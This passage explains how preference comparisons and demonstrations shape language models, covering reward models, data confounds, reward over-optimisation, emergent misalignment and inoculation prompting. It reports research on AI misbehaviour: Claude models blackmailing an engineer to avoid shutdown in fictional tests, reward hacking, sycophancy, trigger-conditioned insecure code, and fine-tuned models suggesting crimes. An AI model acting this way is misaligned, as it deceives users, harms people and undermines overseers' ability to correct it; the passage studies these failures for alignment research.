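The comparisons were more reliable. Judges who ordered the summaries by relevance agreed with 81% of the comparisons that Joachims's rule produced. Agreement was about 80% when the researchers swapped the top two results and 83% when they reversed the whole page. The rule is less affected by the bias towards high positions because it counts a click only when the person has passed over a higher result.

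Under another rule, a clicked result counts as better than the unclicked one just below it. This rule looked even more accurate, at 84%. But it would have been 62% accurate even for someone who always clicked the top result without reading anything, because Google's order was usually right.

People can also compare documents deliberately. In *Here or There*, Carterette, Bennett and colleagues (2008) had six experienced judges assess web pages for 51 queries, either by grading each page on a five-point scale or by choosing between two pages. The median time was 2.9 seconds for a choice and 6.3 seconds for a grade. Judges also agreed with each other more often when they compared pages than when they graded them.

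Comparisons don't necessarily save time overall. Fifteen pages make 105 pairs, but a sorting method could skip most of them because the judges were consistent. If they preferred A to B and B to C, they preferred A to C more than 99% of the time. About 40 comparisons were therefore enough to order 15 pages. At the median speeds, that takes about 115 seconds, compared with 95 seconds to grade all 15.

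### From comparisons to scores

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score, s, and assumes that the probability of a judge preferring A to B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

When two answers have equal scores, the probability that a judge prefers either one is 0.5. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 0.73, and a lead of 2 raises it to 0.88. Under this model, judges can be inconsistent, and they are least consistent when the scores are close.

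A reward model applies this to answers that no judge has seen. Developers usually start with a language model and change its last stage so that it produces a single number. They then train it on the recorded pairs. For each pair, the training penalty is

−log P(chosen answer over rejected answer)

The penalty is 0.13 if the reward model gives the judge's choice a probability of 0.88, and 2.1 if it gives that choice 0.12. Once trained, the reward model can score new answers. A developer can keep the highest-scoring of several answers a language model writes, or use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning.

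If the score is a weighted sum of features, anything the two answers share cancels out, and only their differences affect the result. If all the weights start at zero, the first step of training moves them in the direction of the average features of the chosen answers minus the average features of the rejected ones. Researchers compute a steering vector in the same way. Later steps depend more on the pairs that the model still gets wrong.

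Since only differences between scores matter, adding 10 to every score changes none of the predictions. The scores have no zero point that separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. If the shop's staff compare two rude replies, their choice shows which is less rude, but not that the shop should send neither.

### Accuracy or length?

A comparison also doesn't record why the judge preferred one answer. Suppose that in every pair, the chosen answer is better by one unit of accuracy and longer by one unit of length. The score is

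s = a × accuracy + b × length

The longer, more accurate answer therefore leads by a + b in every pair. If judges choose it 88% of the time, training will give a + b = 2, but it can't determine a or b separately. More pairs of the same kind would only make the estimate of their sum more precise.

Now suppose the reward model compares two answers, one of which is one unit longer and one unit less accurate than the other. The longer answer's lead in reward is b − a. The table shows the predictions of four reward models that fit the original data equally well.

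| Weight on accuracy (a) | Weight on length (b) | Probability of the judge's usual choice in the original pairs | Probability of preferring the longer, less accurate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

If neither weight is negative, the prediction can be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.88. Training methods often slightly penalize the squares of the weights, which would select the third row because that row divides the credit equally. The resulting prediction of 0.50 comes from the penalty, so the developer can't learn anything about the judges from it.

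To find a and b separately, the developer can show judges crossed pairs, in which one answer is more accurate and the other is longer. If judges choose the more accurate answer 73% of the time, then a − b = 1. Together with a + b = 2, this gives a = 1.5 and b = 0.5. With 100 such judgments, the 73% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, which puts a between about 1.3 and 1.8.

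Real answers differ in far more than two ways. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People assume that the student wanted small classes or a liberal arts education, and don't consider that the reason might be Brown's earlier place in the alphabet. The Bradley-Terry model, by contrast, treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible reason.

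### Reading the reasons back from the data

Preference datasets contain thousands of long answers, so developers can't easily find the confounds by reading them. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, used a language model to summarise the choices as a short list of principles:

1. The model looks at each pair and proposes principles that would explain the judge's choice, such as "select the more polite output".
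2. The system groups similar principles together and keeps one from each group.
3. The model applies each remaining principle to all the pairs.
4. The system keeps the principles that most often lead to the judges' choices, and drops any that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs.

To test whether such a list adds anything to the model's default judgments, the researchers reversed every choice in a set of human preferences. Without a list, GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed choices. With a list derived from 65 pairs, it matched 66% of the choices in 65 held-out pairs.

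They also used the method to look for biases in larger datasets, including Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a website compare answers from two anonymous models, and PRISM, which records conversations about values and controversial topics. For each principle, the table shows how many pairs it applied to and how often the judges' choices followed it.

| Select the answer that... | Chatbot Arena: pairs it applied to | Chatbot Arena: choices that followed it | PRISM: pairs it applied to | PRISM: choices that followed it |
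|---|---|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy | 97% | 57% | 97% | 58% |
| has a numbered list | 46% | 62% | 18% | 72% |
| takes a definite stance without nuance | 11% | 57% | 31% | 49% |
| puts neutrality before information | 10% | 41% | 46% | 58% |
| is general and vague | 10% | 27% | 23% | 26% |

Length had a small effect but applied to nearly every pair, while lists had a larger effect on fewer pairs. Neither result proves that judges wanted length or lists for their own sake, since longer answers may contain more information. Findeis and colleagues also warn that different sets of principles may explain the same choices equally well. Putting a reason into words doesn't remove this ambiguity, but it lets people check the reason.

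In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) first examined which preferences each dataset could reveal. If both answers are equally formal in every pair, nobody can learn from the choices whether judges like formality. Participants in PRISM and another dataset, Community Alignment, got the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 different models and varied mainly in tone and in whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment's answers varied more in content, and came from a single model that had to write four answers with diverse values. So the way developers generate the answers limits which preferences they can learn.

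The researchers converted each pair of answers into embeddings, subtracted one from the other, and used a sparse autoencoder to break the difference into a few parts. A language model described each part in words. The researchers then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length. Across seven datasets, these features captured on average 67% of a trained reward model's advantage over guessing. The largest effects included:

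- In LMArena, as Chatbot Arena was by then called, headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points. Refusing the request lowered it by 31.
- In HH-RLHF, an older dataset about helpful and harmless answers, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered it by 14 points.
- In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered it by 34 points.

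The judges' apparent dislike of answers that mention sustainability is probably a confound. Three-quarters of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues read the answers and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. A reward model trained on these choices might give lower scores to any answer that mentions sustainability, even when the user asked about it.

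Judges also tend to reward agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that an answer was more likely to win if it matched the user's views, and that people sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. As with length, we can't tell from the choice alone whether the judge was rewarding good reasoning or flattery.

### Judges who want different things

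Some datasets contradict each other. LMArena's users voted against refusals, often choosing an answer with harmful content instead, whereas HH-RLHF's judges preferred models to refuse violent or illegal requests. Users of Reddit and LMArena also liked flippant jokes, which HH-RLHF's judges disliked. Developers often combine several datasets, and a single reward model then has to fit all of these conflicting choices.

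A reward model trained on the pooled choices of many judges may not match the preferences of any of them. If half the judges strongly prefer lists and the other half strongly prefer paragraphs, answers with lists win 50% of the time and the best single weight for lists is zero, so the format doesn't affect the reward even though every judge cares about it.

In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved that standard preference learning combines judges' preferences according to a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each option by how often it wins against the alternatives.

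- 60% of judges rank them brief, detailed, disclaimers.
- 40% rank them detailed, disclaimers, brief.

If judges see all the pairs equally often, the brief reply wins 60% of its comparisons. The detailed reply wins 70%, because it wins 40% of the time against the brief one and always beats the one with disclaimers. The reward model therefore gives the detailed reply the highest score, although most judges prefer the brief one. If the developer had left out the reply with disclaimers, the brief reply would have scored highest.

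So the outcome depends on which alternatives the developer happened to include, as well as on what people want. The three researchers also noted that judges could gain influence by misreporting their preferences. In this example, the judges who want brief replies could rank the disclaimers above the detailed reply.

### When training exploits the reward model

Small errors in a reward model become more serious when developers use it to train another model. Training reinforces answers with high scores, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. As developers optimise harder for the score, the trained model produces more of these overrated answers. This is called reward over-optimisation, or reward hacking when a model earns a high score without doing what the developer wanted.

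Suppose customers like detail up to a point, and the benefit they get from a reply of L hundred words is L − 0.1L². Judges compared only replies of 100 to 300 words. In that range, the straight line 0.3 + 0.6L closely fits the benefit, so the reward model learns the line.

| Length of reply | Benefit to customers | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 300 words | 2.1 | 2.1 |
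| 500 words | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 words | 0 | 6.3 |
| 1,500 words | −7.5 | 9.3 |

Training on this score improves replies until they reach 500 words. Beyond that length, more training makes them worse, even though the score keeps rising. Testing on more of the original pairs wouldn't reveal the problem, because none of them contains a reply long enough to show it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the same pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). One large reward model stood in for people, and they trained smaller ones on its choices. When they selected the answer that a smaller model scored highest out of many, its quality according to the large model followed

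quality = d × (α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selected answers are from the ones the language model would normally write, and α and β depend on the reward model. Quality rises until d reaches α/(2β) and then falls.

A developer can stop before that point or penalise movement away from the starting model, but finding the peak requires a measure of quality other than the reward model's score. New comparisons are more informative. If staff compared a few 300-word replies with 1,500-word ones, their choices would immediately contradict the straight line. This is one reason to collect new judgments during training, as Wolf and colleagues did.

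Developers can also use the features that Movva and colleagues found to anticipate problems. For example, HH-RLHF's judges may have disliked uncertainty because they wanted helpful answers where possible, but a model trained on their choices might instead learn to sound certain about everything.

### Repairing the data

Crossed pairs are the most direct way to fix a known confound, and they don't have to cover every combination of features. If the score is a weighted sum, one well-chosen kind of pair per feature is enough to determine the weights, much as a teaching set needs only one near miss per required feature. Neural reward models can learn scores more complicated than a weighted sum, so in practice developers would need more kinds of pairs.

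Statistical adjustment can separate two features only if the dataset includes pairs in which they point to different responses. Movva and colleagues could adjust for length because their datasets included such pairs. The accuracy and length example has none, so adjustment could not separate the two.

Developers can also overrule the judges. In LMArena data, Movva and colleagues found the pairs of responses that most clearly set a refusal against unsafe content, and reversed the judges' choice in up to 1,000 of them. A reward model trained on the original choices picked the right answer in 8.9% of safety tests, where guessing would score 25%. A model trained on the revised choices scored 46.2%, with no clear loss on other tests. This worked because the developers already knew what they wanted in those cases, and it differed from the goal reflected in the judges' choices.

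Another option is to ask judges for their reasons. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* uses the example of someone picking mushrooms. If they say they prefer one for its colour and shape, they imply that weight doesn't matter to them, which the choice alone wouldn't show.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested whether reasons improve predictions of people's choices. In their experiments, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose films, with each person making 20 choices. A language model had identified ten features that might matter for each type of choice, such as privacy for the dilemmas and humour for the films. A preference model limited to these features predicted held-out choices better than one limited to ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

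Other participants also saw the reasons the model inferred from each choice and could correct them. The table shows how many percentage points the corrections added to the accuracy of the ten-feature model.

| How participants could correct the reasons | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove each one | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Change how strongly each one applied | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The fall for films was small enough to be due to chance. Corrections helped most when the model had seen only a few choices. People who kept or removed reasons for their film choices clearly preferred the resulting profile of their tastes, even though it predicted their choices no better. Developers should therefore test written reasons on held-out choices as well as asking people whether they endorse them.

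Judges could instead assess each criterion separately. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this preserves more information. A developer who knows which criteria each answer meets, and how much each criterion counts, can work out which answer wins, but knowing only the winner doesn't tell them which criteria each answer met.

Scoring answers one at a time can be less accurate than comparing them, though. In *CriterAlign* (2026), language models predicted which of two pieces of code people would prefer. They were right 47.5% to 50.3% of the time when they scored each piece separately against a list of criteria, 60.4% when they made a single overall comparison, and 61.8% when they compared the pieces on each criterion. The complete method, which also discarded criteria whose verdicts changed when the pieces were shown in the opposite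 order, was right 66.3% of the time.

The criteria for judging answers can also come from comparisons. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports that asking a model what distinguishes two answers produces sharper criteria than asking what makes a good answer. But a feature that distinguishes answers isn't necessarily one that judges prefer. *PReMISE* (2026) notes that the answers in many pairs can differ in length while the longer one wins only about half the time, so its method keeps a criterion only if chosen answers meet it better than rejected ones often enough.

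None of these repairs makes judges agree, but a developer can account for disagreement by estimating separate weights for different people or groups. In the Community Alignment dataset, most judges preferred lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimated that 18% preferred paragraphs. Learning each judge's weight for this feature from 16 of their conversations improved a measure of predictive accuracy by up to 1.1%. The researchers chose a feature of style because adapting to each user's political views could leave people hearing only what they already believe.

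Separate weights suit answers that only one person will read, but not a refund policy that has to be the same for everybody.

### Qualities that people can't define

A written list of criteria often works worse than comparisons for qualities that people recognise but can't define, even though comparisons can be misread in many ways. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* gives the examples of which poem is better, which explanation is clearer and which tone is kinder.

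In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in legal work. They prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to produce work at three levels of quality for each of 30 tasks, such as revising a contract clause in a client's favour. Practising lawyers then either scored the work against detailed criteria written by legal experts or chose the better of two pieces.

The lawyers' comparisons reproduced the intended order much better than the scores did, with an average correlation of 0.91 compared with 0.15. Comparisons also took less than half the time. A single comparison matched the intended order only 67% of the time, compared with 54% for the criteria, so much of the advantage came from combining many judgments.

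The intended order came from the prompts, so the result doesn't prove that comparisons measure legal quality in general. The prompts may have produced differences that are easy to notice side by side but that the criteria didn't cover. If clients care about those differences, omitting them would still be a weakness of the criteria.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage when 15 experts assessed 150 Chinese paintings by both methods. The experts ranked the paintings more consistently when they compared them than when they rated them from 1 to 5, and the gap tended to be larger for more subjective qualities, such as artistic conception. But comparisons alone couldn't place a painting on the five-point scale, so the researchers used paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on as fixed points and ordered the rest by the comparisons.

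The shop could use the same combination for warmth. Staff would compare replies that give the same information at about the same length, so that differences in content or length can't explain their choices. Half the staff would see each pair in the opposite order, to prevent position from affecting the result. All staff would also mark any reply the shop should never send, even if it is the better of the two.

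## Training a model on demonstrations

The shop's staff could skip the comparisons and write the warm replies themselves. Fine-tuning on these demonstrations adjusts a model's weights to make the replies more probable. For a request x and a demonstrated reply y, the training penalty is

−Σ log P(next piece of y | x and the earlier pieces of y)

A piece of text that the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the penalty, while one it gave a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Demonstrations therefore change a model most where they differ from what it would have written.

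Demonstrations also don't include counterexamples. Suppose the shop trains a model on its past replies about late refunds, all written by one curt employee. The model could learn to be curt only about late refunds, or to be curt in general. Both lessons give the demonstrated replies the same probability.

The size principle doesn't favour the narrow lesson just because all thousand examples concern refunds. That would be a strange coincidence if the examples were of general curtness, but the penalty covers only the replies, not how likely the shop was to collect those requests.

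### Bad code and bad advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that a model can learn a broad lesson from narrow demonstrations. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and the effect largely disappeared when the requests gave an educational reason for wanting insecure code. The answers to those requests still contained flawed code, so the stated purpose made the difference. Someone who supplies flawed code for a security lesson is being helpful, unlike someone who slips it into a customer's program.

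In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with bad advice in eight domains, including health, law, car maintenance and maths. For each domain they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They then asked the trained models 44 unrelated questions and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong answers from any of the eight domains caused broad misalignment, but training on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice.

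Harmless demonstrations can also lead a model to give misaligned answers. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on questions about taste in art, music and literature, with answers that expressed very unusual preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model then gave some misaligned answers to unrelated questions, which did not happen after training on popular tastes. It can't have been extending a harmful habit from the examples, because they didn't contain one. Perhaps odd tastes are less typical of a helpful assistant than of some other kind of character, and training moved the model towards that character.

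Emergent misalignment occurs less reliably than these results suggest. When Wang and colleagues trained models on text written by people instead of synthetic answers, broad misalignment appeared only if the model was slightly misaligned before training or slightly incoherent after it. Training on cheating in real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but didn't cause broad misalignment.

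*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that small changes to the training data can strongly affect the result. A few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, but most of that apparent recovery came from a difference in answer length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. It is worth checking whether length also contributed to the quick recovery that Wang and colleagues reported after 200 good examples.

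### Why the broad lesson can be easier

A simple calculation shows how training can spread a behaviour beyond the kind of request where it needed to change. Suppose a model has two adjustable weights. One affects its tendency to misbehave on all requests, and the other only on coding requests. Each weight feeds into a score, s, and the probability of misbehaviour is 1 / (1 + e^−s). The score starts at −5 for all requests, which gives a probability of 0.7%. Training on bad code then raises the score on coding requests to 3, which gives a probability of 95%.

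As with accuracy and length in the preference data, the examples determine the total rise of 8 but not how much of it comes from each weight. If both weights have equally strong effects, ordinary training raises them equally, so the general weight contributes 4 and the score on other requests rises from −5 to −1. If a unit of the general weight has twice the effect of a unit of the coding weight, training also moves the general weight twice as far, so it contributes four-fifths of the rise.

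| Effect of the general weight, relative to the coding weight | Misbehaviour on coding requests | Misbehaviour on other requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 0.7% |
| Equal | 95% | 27% |
| Double | 95% | 80% |

The broad lesson wins when the model already has a strong general feature that training can use.

There is good evidence that language models have such features. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after training on wrong answers. Out of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that most strongly controlled misalignment, including one they called a "toxic persona". Adding its direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed them. (Persona vectors work in the same way.)

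These features seem to come from the text that models learn from before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports finding the relevant directions in models that were not yet misaligned. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered aligned models with individual features and produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text most closely connected to those features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

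Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers in a narrow domain, and it too became broadly misaligned. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written demonstration. If so little information is enough, the model could probably already produce most of the broad behaviour before this training.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to make a model learn only the narrow lesson. They varied the training schedule for one narrow task but found no convincing case in which a model fitted the data equally well and stayed better aligned on other questions, though other methods might still work. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that the task matters too. In a synthetic test with five domains, misalignment spread further from tasks that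 the model had previously learned to do well.

### Adding a sentence that explains the examples

The educational control suggests a remedy: keep the demonstrated answers but change the request to account for them. Two groups published this method in October 2025, and both called it inoculation prompting. Developers add a sentence requesting the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, and leave it out when people use the model.

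In their clearest test, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to do both. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When they instead added a sentence about capitals, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

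The sentence works like a written rule attached to the examples. It attributes the Spanish to an instruction, which leaves the capitals for the model to learn. But every training example includes the sentence, so the examples fit both "always write in Spanish" and "write in Spanish when told to", and a version space would keep both rules. The sentence settles the ambiguity only because it makes the second rule easier for the model to learn.

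Tan and colleagues argue that the sentence makes the behaviour less surprising, so training has less to change. In the calculation above, suppose a sentence asking for bad code raises the score on coding requests by 6, so that it starts at 1 instead of −5. Training then has to add only 2, and if the weights are equally strong, the general weight contributes 1 of that. After training, with the sentence removed, the chance of misbehaviour on other requests is 1.8%, compared with 27% without inoculation.

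The same calculation predicts that the model would rarely write insecure code without the sentence, but this was wrong in one important case. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and unusual tastes. Broad misalignment almost disappeared, but the models kept the narrow behaviour from each dataset. They suggest this happened because the sentence described the broad trait and not the narrow one. The content of the sentence therefore affects which behaviour remains, and a placebo sentence about writing code for users, with no mention of errors, had no protective effect.

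Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether models can learn a useful skill from flawed demonstrations. They used four kinds of data:

- Programs that passed the test shown in the request by hard-coding its answer. Two of four inoculation sentences produced a model that solved more problems correctly than it had before training, even though every demonstration cheated.
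- Restaurant reviews in which any mention of ambience went with a high rating. The researchers reversed this confound in the test, and the best sentence recovered most of the accuracy that it had cost.
- Maths conversations in which the user was always right, so the model also learned to agree with wrong answers. Most sentences that presented the user's answer as correct reduced this.
- Persuasive but abusive replies from Reddit. Four of five sentences made the trained model's replies less abusive than adding a safety instruction only at the time of use.

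A developer can choose between candidate sentences by checking, before training, how strongly each one brings out the unwanted behaviour. In four of five cases, this strength correlated with how well the sentence worked, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth case, none of the sentences could get the model to cheat. That model was Qwen-2-7B, which had no instruction training. Some of the sentences still worked in training, so reduced surprise can't be the whole explanation.

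### What inoculation leaves behind

Inoculation requires developers to know about the fault in advance, and its effect depends heavily on wording. In the maths conversations, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that sentences meant to bring out bad advice often failed to do so, possibly because the model rejected the request. The best of ten rewordings asked the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

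Prompts may also still bring out the unwanted behaviour after inoculation. Tan and colleagues found that short instructions about writing code could trigger broad misalignment in inoculated models, even though these instructions had not appeared in training and didn't ask for anything malicious. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model more likely to misbehave when asked to.

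*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports results for a related method that ties unsafe behaviour to an invented marker meaning something like "quarantine". The model misbehaved on 21% of test questions similar to its training data and 17% of less similar ones. Mentioning a quarantine in the prompt raised these rates to 51% and 37%, and mentioning a simulation raised them to 43% and 33%. Telling the model it was not in quarantine often brought out the behaviour too.

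Developers can't reliably find prompts that bring the behaviour back by looking for similar wording. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared prompts by the activations they produced in Qwen2.5 models. Those that brought the behaviour back tended to produce activations close to those from the inoculated training examples, and this similarity predicted the behaviour better than similarity of wording or meaning did. The paper found a correlation across two behaviours, which doesn't show that the activations cause the behaviour to return.

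### Good behaviour that doesn't spread

Good examples sometimes teach a model too little, unlike the bad examples in emergent misalignment, which teach it too much. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a fault that Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models: in fictional scenarios, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI always passed up the unethical option. They then tried answers that also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice. To get these, they gave the model that wrote the answers an extra instruction about values, which they deleted before training. In a third dataset, the user rather than the AI faced the dilemma, and the AI gave advice. The table shows average misbehaviour on three tests covering blackmail, sabotaging research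 and framing someone for a crime. Dataset sizes are in tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes.

| Additional training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good choices in similar dilemmas, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good choices with better reasoning | about 3% |
| Good choices with better reasoning, 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
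| Advice to users, without the final rewriting of answers | 19% |

The last row shows that a different setting wasn't enough by itself. In the full method, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, and most of the benefit depended on this step.

Training on similar dilemmas improved Claude's results on the three tests but not on separate automated audits, which look for many kinds of misbehaviour. The advice dataset produced the best overall result on an older version of those audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on similar dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. In very different situations, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, though the two models also differ in other ways.

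Training on documents and stories also improved behavior in situations the stories didn't cover. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on fiction in which AIs behaved well, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Stories may help because they can include a character's reasons as well as actions, but the researchers aren't sure which parts of the stories matter.

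Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more in a test scenario that gave the AI a different name, which suggests that its original safety training had taught it how Claude in particular behaves. If the AI in the demonstrations is always Claude, they fit both "Claude behaves well" and "an AI in my position behaves well."

Despite the progress with advice and stories, Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Why would bad behaviour spread from narrow examples when good behaviour often doesn't?

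Part of the answer may be how surprising the training examples were to the model. Sonnet 4 already made the right choice in 78% of the test dilemmas, and the first dataset consisted largely of answers that a Claude model gave without special instructions, so training had little to correct. Insecure code, by contrast, was very unlike GPT-4o's normal answers. Kutasov and colleagues report a result in their appendix that fits this explanation: putting a "ruthless" instruction before very well-behaved answers during training reduced misbehaviour further. This is inoculation in reverse, because the instruction makes the good answers more surprising and so gives training more to change.

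### Failures of specification and of learning

When a model learns the wrong lesson, the fault may lie in the examples or in how the model learned from them. If the wrong lesson fits every example, the examples don't fully specify what we want. If some examples contradict the lesson and the model follows it anyway, the fault is in the learning.

By this standard, emergent misalignment from a dataset of nothing but insecure code is a failure of specification, although the model's existing features determine how it behaves in cases the examples don't cover. A dataset that Tan and colleagues made for another purpose supports this. It had 6,000 insecure programs whose requests contained a trigger, and 6,000 secure programs whose requests did not. The trained model learned this distinction, giving misaligned answers when the trigger was present and aligned ones otherwise. But its misalignment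 still extended beyond code, because no example paired the trigger with a good answer on another subject.

Training on Kutasov and colleagues' first dataset led to both kinds of failure. The model still misbehaved in 15% of the tests, even though the demonstrations covered very similar dilemmas, which looks like weak learning. The lack of improvement on separate audits is more a specification failure, since the demonstrations also fit the lesson "don't fall for this kind of scenario".

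A clear failure of learning is easier to produce in a very small model. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks to copy either the first or the last symbol of a five-symbol string, depending on the examples that came before the string. They trained some networks on both tasks equally from the start, and others on 90% of one task at first, moving gradually to an even mixture. They then trained the networks to refuse one task, and included normal examples of the other in 10% of the data.

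Those normal examples show that the network shouldn't refuse everything, but networks first trained equally on both tasks often also refused the task they should still have performed, particularly early in the refusal training. Networks first trained mostly on one task rarely did. Both groups were trained on the same refusal examples, so the difference came from what they had learned before.

The researchers traced the effect to how the networks did the two tasks. When they disabled one component in the networks trained on an uneven mixture, accuracy on copying the first symbol fell to 2%, while accuracy on copying the last stayed at 99%. In the networks given equal practice on both tasks, disabling the same component lowered accuracy to 52% on the first symbol and 43% on the last. Both tasks depended on that component in these networks, and refusal training had modified it. Only 22 of the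 100 networks with equal practice had learned both tasks well enough for this comparison, while all 100 trained on an uneven mixture had. Whether the order of training has a similar effect in large language models is unknown.

To separate the two kinds of failure, developers can keep the model and add examples that contradict the wrong lesson, or train a different model on the same examples. If the two models learn different lessons, that points to a failure of learning only when the examples already rule out what one of them learned, because models can also differ when the examples allow both lessons.

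The shop could begin by adding friendly replies about parcels and complaints to its training set of curt replies about late refunds. If the model then becomes friendly on other subjects too, such as gift cards, the original set was incomplete. If it stays curt about parcels after training on hundreds of friendly replies about them, the examples are no longer ambiguous on that point, and the shop should look at the training method or try another model.

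## Checking whether the examples conveyed the goal

Adding friendly replies to a curt training set may fix the fault the shop noticed, but the model could have learned other things that nobody has looked for. To find out, the shop has to compare what the model does with what staff want, on cases it didn't use in the specification.

### Testing on unseen cases

Search researchers check whether a searcher's examples conveyed the goal with residual-collection evaluation. They remove every document the searcher has already judged, then score the old and new queries on the rest. This lowers the scores, but Salton and Buckley point out that the difference between the two queries' scores stays correct.

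To compare several sets of examples, researchers have to remove the same documents from every test. Otherwise a query built from one document would be tested on different documents than a query built from 800. So in the 2008 TREC experiment, Buckley and Robertson removed the largest set from all the results. They worried that this would leave too few relevant documents for accurate scores, so they also scored the systems with fewer documents removed. This raised the mean average precision of Brown University's system from 0.21 to 0.37, but hardly changed the order of the systems. Comparisons on such a test are therefore more reliable than the scores, which depend heavily on which documents are removed.

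The shop should also remove near-copies, such as other replies based on the same template. If it tries three sets of examples, it should test all three on replies that appear in none of them.

The test also needs cases that the system rejected. *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (Cormack and Grossman, 2017) recounts a study of people who stopped searching when they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but had found 20%. If the shop's system flags bad replies and staff read only the flagged ones, they'll never see the bad replies it missed.

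### How far people agree

The people who supply the labels for a test often disagree. In 2008, two TREC assessors judged each of 767 documents. Both accepted 85, both rejected 567, and they disagreed about the other 115. They agreed on 85% of the documents, but both accepted only 42% of the 200 that at least one accepted. Buckley and Robertson note that earlier studies found similar levels of agreement.

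In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000), Ellen Voorhees of NIST investigated whether differences between people's relevance judgments make comparisons between search systems unreliable. She scored the same systems using different people's judgments. In one experiment, three assessors independently judged documents for each search. The systems' scores changed with the assessor, but their order stayed much the same. NIST gives the average Kendall's tau between the rankings as 0.938. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so about 97% of the pairs of systems kept their order.

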